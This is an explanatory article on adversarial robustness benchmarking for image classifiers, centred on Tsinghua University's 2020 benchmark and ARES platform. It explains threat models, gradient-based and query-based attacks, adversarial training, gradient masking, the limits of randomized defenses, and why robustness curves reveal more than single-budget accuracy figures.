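# Adversarial robustness benchmarking at Tsinghua University and the ARES platform

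## What are adversarial examples, and what does a robustness benchmark measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, which an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) originally labels correctly. An attacker then shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier returns a different label, often with high confidence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

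Researchers build robustness benchmarks to compare how well models withstand attacks. They run a set of attacks on a set of models, under stated limits on the attacker, and count how often each model still answers correctly. In 2020 Dong, Fu and colleagues published one of the larger benchmarks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, together with the software now called ARES. Yinpeng Dong was the first author, and Jun Zhu and Hang Su, of the computer science department at Tsinghua University in Beijing, were the corresponding authors. All three had previously worked on attacks, including a 2018 method that adds momentum to an iterated attack.

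The benchmark uses two widely used collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The standard version of ImageNet has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, from which the Tsinghua group drew 1,000 at random. Image size matters because an attacker may alter every number in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), while a typical ImageNet classifier takes in 150,000 or more.

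### The perturbation budget

A limit ε, called the perturbation budget, defines "slightly" numerically. If x is the original image and x′ is the altered one, the attacker must keep the size of the difference, ‖x′ − x‖, at or below ε. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes.

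Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, the most common setting for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker raise or lower each of the original values by up to 8, so a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Papers often write the same budget as 0.031.

With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, an attacker could change a single colour value from 0 to the maximum, or change all 3,072 values by about 4.6 steps each. Only the second change is allowed under the ℓ∞ budget.

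In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that a linear model is enough to explain why changes as small as eight steps out of 255 can do damage. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. For a fixed budget ε, the shift grows with the size of the image, so many changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large one. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

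Researchers choose ε small enough that the true label doesn't change, so a cat altered by 8/255 is still plainly a cat. They don't think these norms describe real attackers well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the ℓp threat model (the general name for budgets of this kind) "highly limited", but defend it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Success proves much less, because a model can withstand every change within 8/255 and still fail when someone rotates the picture.

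### Goal, capability and knowledge

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues treat a threat model as a condition for doing science, since without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because the attacker can then replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

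An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder. They are also sometimes a more informative test, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, which is a minor error.

On the attacker's capability, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), the longer preprint of the Tsinghua paper, separates two versions of the task. In the first, the attacker has a fixed budget for how much the image may change and looks for the most damaging image within it. In the second, the attacker looks for the smallest change that fools the model. That smallest change also shows whether an attack can succeed at any given budget. If it has size 0.02 for a particular image,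 an attack on that image can succeed with a budget of 0.02 or more, but not with a smaller one.

The Tsinghua scheme divides attackers into four levels by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and knows how any defense works. The other three are black-box attackers, who cannot look inside the model. A transfer-based attacker has the training data, uses it to train a substitute model, and attacks the substitute, because adversarial examples for one model often fool another. A score-based attacker can send images to the real model and see the probability it assigns to each class. A decision-based attacker can also send images, but sees only the predicted label. Both score-based and decision-based attackers can make only a limited number of queries.

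Carlini and colleagues recommend testing models against attackers with white-box access, even though such access is unrealistic for many deployed systems. They follow a principle that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak. A model that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, while the reverse does not hold.

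### Attacks that follow the gradient

Most white-box attacks use gradients, as training does. During training, an algorithm measures the model's error with a loss function J, computes the gradient of J with respect to the parameters, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and adjusts them to increase the loss, while the parameters stay fixed.

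The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the true label and ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes, one for each pixel value, that the attacker uses to decide which way to change each value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value with a nonzero slope moves up or down by the full ε. This is the worst perturbation that the ℓ∞ budget allows for a linear model with two classes, but it is a guess for a deep network, because the slopes may be quite different a short distance from x.

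Kurakin and colleagues made the obvious repair, which is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is a fraction of ε. After each step, the clip function brings any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid pixel range, back within those limits. In their experiments, Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one unit out of 255 per step and used ten steps for a budget of 8.

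Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, follows the same rule but starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from x. The attacker can then restart it many times and keep the best result. For the ℓ2 norm, each step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. BIM and PGD perform so similarly that the Tsinghua group ran only BIM.

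Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They conceded that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods would not find.

### Adversarial training

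The same paper turned the attack into a defense. Write θ for the model's parameters and δ for the perturbation. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is an attack: find the worst permitted change to this image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, on the images that the attack produced. In practice, for each batch of training images, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current model, replaces the images with the results, and updates the parameters on those.

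An earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner step and trained on an equal mix of clean and altered images. On handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. That test used the same weak attack as the training, and later work found serious shortcomings in one-step training. The PGD version, which the Tsinghua papers label PGD-AT, has held up much better. It requires several extra gradient computations per training step, and its models are usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

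### Why nobody reports the exact figure

Ideally, a robustness benchmark would report robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. There are too many perturbations to test one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number settings. That gives up to 17 to the power 3,072 versions of one image, a number with about 3,780 digits.

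There are better methods than enumeration, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. These networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we know which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues found ways to skip most of the patterns and proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, but image classifiers are vastly bigger. Methods have improved since, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes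 hard cases as often infeasible within a reasonable computing budget.

Researchers put upper and lower bounds on a model's true robust accuracy. Suppose a model labels 850 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, and an attack then finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. That leaves 450 images, so robust accuracy is at most 45%. An attack can give only an upper bound, because it may miss some adversarial examples.

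A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image, so certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. To keep the computation manageable, many verifiers overestimate what the attacker can do. Interval bound propagation, for example, works layer by layer, calculating a range for each unit that is certain to contain its value under any permitted change. These ranges are wider than necessary, so the proof can fail on an image that is safe. If the verifier certifies 300 of the 1,000 images in the example, robust accuracy is at least 30%, and the 150 images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked remain undecided.

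A benchmark could in principle report both lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues chose to report only upper bounds because the lower bounds from certificates are often far below the true value, particularly for models that were not trained for certification. Kaulen and colleagues note that models trained for certification generally do far worse on clean images. The Tsinghua benchmark also relies on attacks, so its accuracy figures, like nearly all published ones for large classifiers, are upper bounds, which are less informative when the attacks are weak.

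### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Measured robust accuracy can be misleadingly high because the attack is weak or because the defense deprives the attack of useful gradients. Suppose a classifier coarsely rounds all pixel values before processing the image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient that reaches the pixels is zero, and FGSM, BIM and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. Measured accuracy stays high even though adversarial examples still exist, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the masking follows from the defense's design. It distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong (as with rounding), gradients that vary at random because the defense is random, and gradients that vanish or explode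 over very long computations.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from a single leading conference, all of which supposedly withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on this effect, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, without exceeding the limits on the attacker set in each defense's paper. When a defense used rounding or a similar step, they ran it unchanged to compute the output but ignored that step when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction. When a defense used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

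According to the same paper, something is wrong if a one-step attack beats an iterated one, if black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Attacks should also succeed more often as the budget grows, and an unlimited budget should bring accuracy down to zero, since the attacker can then replace the whole picture. These last two checks require testing a model at several budgets, which is one practical reason to plot accuracy against budget.

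An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues consider it central to any serious evaluation. They give very little weight to standard attacks with default settings, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defenses they examined, although almost all of these had come with an adaptive evaluation by their own authors. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

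This makes benchmarking difficult, because a benchmark has to run the same procedure on many models with a reasonable amount of computation. The Tsinghua group ran many attacks at many settings, and used modified gradients to attack defenses known to mask their gradients. AutoAttack, an alternative, uses a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

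## What did the 2020 Tsinghua benchmark test, and what did it find?

Dong and colleagues built their benchmark because published evaluations were too limited to compare. Most researchers tested a new defense against only a few attacks under limited threat models, and many tested a new attack on only a few models. They usually reported accuracy under a chosen limit on the size of the change to the input, or the median size of the smallest change that fooled the model. Attacks and defenses also kept overtaking each other in what the paper calls an "arms race". Iterated attacks got past training on FGSM examples, stronger optimisation attacks got past the later defensive distillation, and adaptive attacks got past defenses that randomized or denoised the image.

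### The DEEPSEC precedent

DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, was an earlier attempt at a common test. They rewrote many published attacks and defenses to fit one interface and compared them. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), Nicholas Carlini of Google argued that the results were so flawed that other researchers should disregard most of them.

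His most serious objection was that Ling and colleagues generated adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested each defended model on the same images. That measures whether examples transfer between models, which is a much easier test for a defense than a direct attack. They also scored each defense by its average result over all attacks, although a real attacker would pick the most effective one. Some of the averages combined attacks that used different norms.

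DEEPSEC also had coding errors. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, its version of FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's reached 66% on the same model. For PGD adversarial training, Ling and colleagues used a small network, mixed clean images into the training data and stopped after 20 passes instead of 83. They then concluded that FGSM training, the weaker kind, worked better. They gave no error bars, and when Carlini ran their FGSM code 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Some of their budgets were meaningless, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey.

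Dong and colleagues knew of this critique and described in their paper's appendix how they tried to avoid the same faults. They attacked each defended model directly. They used the original code and trained weights from each defense's inventors, which removed one source of error, though they still had to write the attacks. They plotted a separate curve for each attack instead of averaging across attacks (the next section explains how). They also adapted the white-box attacks to defenses that mask their gradients.

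The benchmark's main results table has no error bars. The researchers also ran each attack with the same settings on every model and left the effect of those settings to future work, though the settings turn out to matter a good deal for the randomized defenses.

### The attacks

The benchmark has 15 attacks but 12 distinct methods, because FGSM, BIM and MIM each appear as both a white-box and a transfer-based attack.

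| What the attacker has | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients (white-box) | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DeepFool, C&W |
| A substitute model (transfer-based) | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DIM |
| Output probabilities (score-based) | ZOO, NES, SPSA, NATTACK |
| Predicted labels only (decision-based) | Boundary, Evolutionary |

DeepFool, C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner), ZOO and the two decision-based attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, and the rest keep the change within a fixed limit. MIM, developed by the Tsinghua group, adds momentum to BIM. At each step it adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size, to the sum of the earlier ones and moves in the direction of the total, so a single odd gradient has less influence. DIM further reduces reliance on quirks of the substitute model by randomly shrinking the image to between 90% and 100% of its size and padding it back to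 full size before computing each gradient.

Score-based attackers have no gradient, so NES and SPSA estimate one. They pick a random direction u, query the model a small distance σ to either side of the current image, and see how much the score changes:

estimated gradient = average over q directions of [ J(x + σu) − J(x − σu) ] / 2σ · u

NES and SPSA differ only in how they draw u, with NES using Gaussian numbers and SPSA using random plus and minus ones. Dong and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and q to 100. By the formula, each step then takes 200 queries, so their cap of 20,000 queries allows about 100 steps. ZOO applies the same idea to one pixel value at a time.

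NATTACK searches for a distribution of adversarial examples rather than a single one. It samples candidate images from a Gaussian distribution, queries the model on them, and shifts the distribution's mean towards the candidates that most misled the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), who introduced the method in *NATTACK*, argue that it works even where a model's output is not smooth enough for reliable gradient estimates.

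The Boundary attack needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts from an image the model misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes random steps along the edge of the wrong class towards the original image. The Evolutionary attack works the same way but uses its earlier successful steps to choose which directions to try, so it needs fewer queries.

### The models and settings

Of the 16 models, eight classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet images. One model in each group has no defense. Dong and colleagues sort the defenses into five overlapping categories.

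- **Robust training:** PGD-AT, TRADES, DeepDefense and Convex on CIFAR-10, and three adversarially trained models on ImageNet (Ens-AT, ALP and FD).
- **Input transformation:** JPEG compression on both datasets, and Bit-Red on ImageNet, which reduces the number of colour levels.
- **Randomization:** RSE on CIFAR-10, which adds noise inside the network, and R&P and RandMix on ImageNet. R&P resizes and pads each image at random.
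- **Model ensembles:** ADP, which combines three networks that its training pushes to disagree in their errors, and RSE again.
- **Certified defenses:** Convex and RandMix again, since both come with proofs.

Other researchers had already broken several of these defenses. Dong and colleagues included them anyway to see how they behave under every kind of attacker, and they tested defenses outside the threat models they were designed for. Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC for doing that without warning readers. The Tsinghua paper lists each defense's intended threat model so that readers can take it into account.

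The group ran nearly every attack in targeted and untargeted versions (DeepFool is untargeted only), and most under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. C&W, ZOO and the two decision-based attacks use only the ℓ2 norm. For targeted attacks, the group picked the target at random from the wrong labels. White-box BIM took 20 steps of 0.15ε, and the transfer version took 10. When the group varied the number of steps or queries, it fixed the ℓ∞ perturbation budget at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

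### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the percentage of all CIFAR-10 test images that each model still classified correctly after untargeted ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 8/255.

| Model | No attack | BIM, white-box | BIM, transfer | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 87.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 55.8 |
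| Convex | 66.3 | 34.3 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 39.7 | 33.1 |
| DeepDefense | 79.7 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 80.9 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| RSE | 86.1 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP | 94.1 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 2.4 |

The white-box BIM attack fools the undefended model on every image, while PGD-AT retains 48.3% accuracy and TRADES 56.8%. ADP has the best accuracy on clean images but loses nearly all of it under the attack. Tianyu Pang, who co-wrote the benchmark, had also co-invented ADP, so the group reported a poor result for its own work. PGD-AT and TRADES use the same large network, but DeepDefense uses a very simple one with five layers, so the table can't show how much of the difference between models comes from the training method.

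NATTACK, a black-box attack, beats white-box BIM on TRADES, Convex, JPEG and ADP, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. The margin is only about a point for TRADES and Convex but almost ten points for ADP. The 20-step BIM figure is therefore too high for those four models, and the NATTACK figure may be too high as well.

The scores in the transfer column mostly reflect the choice of substitute, the model used to make the adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues used TRADES (and PGD-AT when TRADES was the target), because examples made on the weaker models hardly ever fooled these two. Even the undefended model scores 70.3% under this attack, because examples made on TRADES transfer poorly to it, not because it is robust. An attacker trying to fool an undefended model would more sensibly use an undefended substitute.

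### The five findings

First, the ranking of two defenses can depend on the attack's settings. Under white-box attacks, TRADES is more robust than PGD-AT at a perturbation budget of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. The group concluded that researchers should report curves showing robustness across a range of settings.

Second, PGD-based adversarial training gave the most robust models. On ImageNet, FD, which combines this training with denoising layers, was the most robust model under white-box attacks. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were also comparatively robust to ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and FD was also less accurate on them. It classified 64.3% correctly, compared with 78.0% for the undefended ImageNet model, although that model uses a different network.

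The third finding, that randomized defenses are "quite resistant" to query-based attacks, is the most doubtful of the five and is discussed further below.

Fourth, input transformations such as JPEG help slightly, and sometimes help a lot against query attacks. The evidence for the larger benefit comes mainly from ImageNet, since on CIFAR-10 JPEG keeps only 2.1% accuracy under NES. Dong and colleagues suggested combining these simple methods with other defenses.

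Fifth, the newer transfer attacks, MIM and DIM, fooled the target models more often than BIM on ImageNet but did only about as well as BIM on CIFAR-10, where PGD-AT kept 70.2% against BIM, 70.4% against MIM and 70.0% against DIM. Dong and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger images give BIM more room to "overfit" the substitute model by exploiting peculiarities that other models don't share. This is plausible, but the substitute also differed between the datasets. It was an adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary ResNet-152 on ImageNet, and the benchmark has no experiment that separates the two explanations.

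In their 2019 preprint, Dong and colleagues added that new results might strengthen or falsify these findings. Some results relevant to the third finding already existed.

### Do randomized defenses really resist query attacks?

Liu, Cheng and colleagues introduced random self-ensemble (RSE) in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017). They add fresh Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, during both training and use. To classify an image, the program runs the network several times and adds up the probabilities. For CIFAR-10 and a VGG network, the type also used in the Tsinghua benchmark, they chose a standard deviation of 0.2 for the noise on the image itself, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

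RSE keeps 79.7% accuracy under NES, more than any other model in the table and only about six points below its accuracy with no attack. It keeps 48.6% under NATTACK and 23.5% under white-box BIM. RSE's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 23.5%, and the 79.7% reflects a failure of NES. The median change that NES needed to fool RSE was 0.293, or about 75 of the 255 colour steps, while white-box BIM needed fewer than five steps.

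NES fails because it relies on small differences between scores. If the scores from the two queries on either side of the image should differ by 0.002, but random noise in the model shifts each score by about 0.05, the random error in the difference is about 0.07, or 35 times the signal. The attacker then learns almost nothing about which way to change the image. Averaging over n repetitions reduces the error only by a factor of √n, so the attacker would have to repeat each pair of queries about 1,250 times to bring the error down to the size of the signal.

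*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that even a little noise added to the image keeps the attacker's estimate from converging to the true gradient. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied a similar defense in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and found that its effectiveness depends on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's test step μ. Their upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². With noise of 0.02, raising the test step from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers this bound by a factor of almost 60. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, NES almost never failed when noise and step were both 0.01. However, larger steps give a less accurate gradient estimate, which limits how far an attacker can raise them.

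The Tsinghua group used a test step of 0.001 for every model, including RSE, whose noise is around 0.2. That noise is about 200 times the step, which is close to the worst possible setting for the attacker.

Qin and colleagues also attacked a version of RSE, after tuning the test step and the number of repeated queries for each attack. At a budget of 0.05, NES failed on 39.6% of images and a random-search method called Square failed on 24.3%. Against an adversarially trained model, NES failed on 80.7% and Square on 49.9%. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the Tsinghua table because the budget is larger than 8/255 and the network is different. But the ranking under NES is the reverse of the one in the Tsinghua table, where RSE is well ahead of both adversarially trained models.

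The clearest counterexample came before the benchmark, in May 2019, when Li and colleagues reported that NATTACK fooled RSE on 100% of the CIFAR-10 images RSE had classified correctly, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255). It also succeeded on 96.5% of images against random resizing and padding on ImageNet. They allowed up to 600 rounds of 300 queries, or 180,000 queries per image, and retuned the attack for images it had not yet fooled. Dong and colleagues stopped at 20,000 queries and used 100 per round. Li and colleagues' more extensive attack probably explains most of the gap between 48.6% and zero, although the two groups' copies of RSE also differed (Li and colleagues measured 91.4% accuracy on clean images, against 86.1% in the benchmark).

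Attackers who see only labels can get around randomized defenses in a similar way. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) first confirmed that the usual attacks are fragile. When they made a digit classifier return a wrong label on one query in twenty, HopSkipJump, a leading decision-based attack, needed changes almost four times as large as before. The Boundary attack was weakened in the same way, which probably explains why RSE did well against it in the Tsinghua tests. One step of HopSkipJump is a binary search for the edge of the class, and a single wrong label can send the search to the wrong place.

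PopSkipJump replaces this step with a search that allows for wrong answers. It estimates how noisy the model is near the current image and calculates how many queries it needs to match the gradient estimate HopSkipJump gets from a noiseless model. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on networks with random dropout, Gaussian input noise, or random cropping and resizing, and found almost no extra robustness in any of them. At high noise levels, though, an attack could take a million queries.

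So noise forces attackers to use more queries, and how far that protects a system depends on how many queries its owner will tolerate. Qin and colleagues are more hopeful than the others. When they repeated each query ten times against their own defense and raised the query limit tenfold, the failure rate of NES on CIFAR-10 fell only from 48.4% to 34.2%. They take this, together with their theory, as evidence that averaging has limited value to the attacker. The theory is weaker support than the experiment because it gives upper bounds on the attacker's error, which can be high even when the error is low.

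Randomness can also help the attacker. If an altered image fools the model on one try in ten, an attacker who submits it twenty times has an 88% chance of fooling the model at least once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defenses against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible, because it can make them less secure and harder to test.

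Researchers have begun to look for other defenses against query attacks. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) say in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that determined attackers get past random defenses by averaging or by making more queries. Their own defense, which has no randomness to average away, adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them is misleading. This can slow down a score-based attacker, but it never changes the top label, so every image that fooled the original model still fools the defended one.

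## How is a robustness curve computed, and what does it show that one number hides?

Each figure in the CIFAR-10 table above is an accuracy under attack, for one model, one attack and one perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues define it as

Acc = (1/N) · Σ 1[ C(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ ]

Here C is the classifier, N is the number of test images, yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ, and A(xᵢ) is the altered image that the attack returns under a budget of ε. 1[ ] equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of images that the classifier labels correctly after the attack.

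They also report the attack success rate, which for an untargeted attack is

Asr = (1/M) · Σ 1[ C(xᵢ) = yᵢ and C(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ ]

where M is the number of images that the classifier labels correctly with no attack. Images that it got wrong from the start don't count as successes. For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of all N images that end up with the label the attacker chose.

Two models can differ more in accuracy under attack than in how often the attack succeeds. In the CIFAR-10 table, PGD-AT is 14 points more accurate than Convex under white-box BIM. But assuming that images misclassified before the attack stay misclassified, BIM succeeds on 44.7% of the images PGD-AT had classified correctly and 48.3% of those Convex had, a gap of less than four points. Most of Convex's deficit under attack comes from its poor accuracy on clean images.

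Both measures also change with the perturbation budget and with attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or queries, so the benchmark has two kinds of robustness curve. One plots accuracy (or attack success) against the budget at a fixed attack strength. The other plots it against attack strength at a fixed budget.

### Finding the smallest successful budget

The first curve can be computed from the smallest budget d at which the attack succeeds on each image. Accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images with d greater than ε. An image that the model misclassifies with no attack has d = 0. Finding d for each image is quicker than rerunning the attack at every budget.

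Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool and C&W search for d directly, so one run per image yields the whole curve. For attacks with a fixed budget, such as BIM, Dong and colleagues find d by binary search. Suppose the search covers budgets from 0 to 16/255. It tries 8/255 first, continues in the lower half if the attack succeeds and in the upper half if it fails, and keeps halving the range. Four tries narrow d to a range 1/255 wide. Ten tries with 20-step BIM take 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 20 for accuracy at a single budget.

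This works only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A perfect attack has that property, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, but a real attack may not. For example, an attack might succeed from 3/255 to 5/255, fail from 6/255 to 8/255, and succeed again from 9/255 upwards. When the search tries 8/255 and the attack fails, it discards all smaller budgets and settles on 9/255. The curve then counts the image as robust at 8/255, even though an attacker with that budget could use the adversarial example of size 3/255.

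FGSM is especially prone to this because it takes a single step, so raising ε moves the image along a straight line, which can enter the region of a wrong class and then leave it. Dong and colleagues say in their appendix that they ran a line search before the binary search for FGSM. They don't explain why, but this problem is the likely reason. A line search tries larger and larger budgets until the attack first succeeds, and the binary search then refines the answer between the last failure and that success. The line search can still miss a narrow region that lies between two of the budgets it tries.

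For BIM they used only the binary search. The risk is smaller because BIM can adjust its direction between steps. Some risk remains because the step size grows with ε, so the attack follows a different path at each budget.

When accuracy is computed by counting images according to d, it can never rise as ε grows, however poorly the attack works. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack probably flawed if its success rate ever falls when the budget increases, and a curve made this way hides that sign. Checking for it requires running the attack separately at several fixed budgets.

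### An example with ten images

Suppose an attack finds the following smallest successful budgets, in 255ths, for ten images on each of two models.

- **Model A:** 0, 6, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12
- **Model B:** 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24

Each model gets one image wrong with no attack. To find a model's accuracy at 8/255, count the values above 8, which gives eight images for A and six for B. The same count at other budgets gives the two curves:

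| Budget (in 255ths) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A (%) | 90 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of B (%) | 90 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

A paper that reports accuracy at 8/255 would put A ahead by 20 points, while one that reports it at 12/255 would put B ahead by 50. The median smallest change, another common summary, is 10/255 for A and 11.5/255 for B, so it favours B and hides the fact that B loses three images to changes of 5/255 or less. The curves cross between 9/255 and 10/255. A's accuracy stays high up to the usual budget and then falls sharply, while B is weak against small changes but still classifies half its images correctly at budgets well above the one where A's accuracy reaches zero.

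### Earlier and parallel work on curves

Carlini and colleagues called for robustness curves in February 2019, ten months before Dong and colleagues released the Tsinghua preprint, and recommended the same two shortcuts for computing them. They listed a missing curve among the flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness, and wanted the budget axis to extend until the attack succeeds on every image. They wanted the curves chiefly for finding broken attacks, while Dong and colleagues also wanted them as the main way to compare models.

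*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, summer 2019) introduced the name "robustness curve" and defined it as the probability, for each ε, that some change of size ε or less makes the classifier wrong. This is a property of the classifier and does not depend on any attack. The paper left estimating the curve for deep networks to later work. The Tsinghua curves estimate it with particular attacks, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

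Göpfert and colleagues also proved that for a linear classifier, switching between the usual norms only stretches or compresses the curve. With a curved boundary between classes, the curve's shape can change. In one of their examples, every data point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at a budget of 1. The same points lie at various ℓ∞ distances from the parabola, so the ℓ∞ curve climbs in steps.

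In a follow-up from the same group at Bielefeld University, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) argued for using curves to compare classifiers. They proved that for any two separate finite lists of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second is more robust at every budget on the other. In principle, then, testing at a finite set of budgets cannot establish which model is better at all budgets. The proof relies on specially constructed data, so it does not show how often real models behave like this.

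Risse and colleagues also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, and only five examined a wide range. Reporting one budget may encourage training methods that target that budget. When Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, both curves changed slope at about the budget used in training. The researchers suggest that training may have pushed the class boundaries just past that point and little further, which would produce a profile like model A's.

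### Do real rankings reverse at budgets that matter?

In the Tsinghua benchmark's main example, TRADES leads at ε = 0.05, but PGD-AT leads at 0.15. The older summaries don't show this reversal because both favor TRADES. It is ahead under BIM at 8/255, and the median change needed to fool it is larger, at 0.037 against 0.030.

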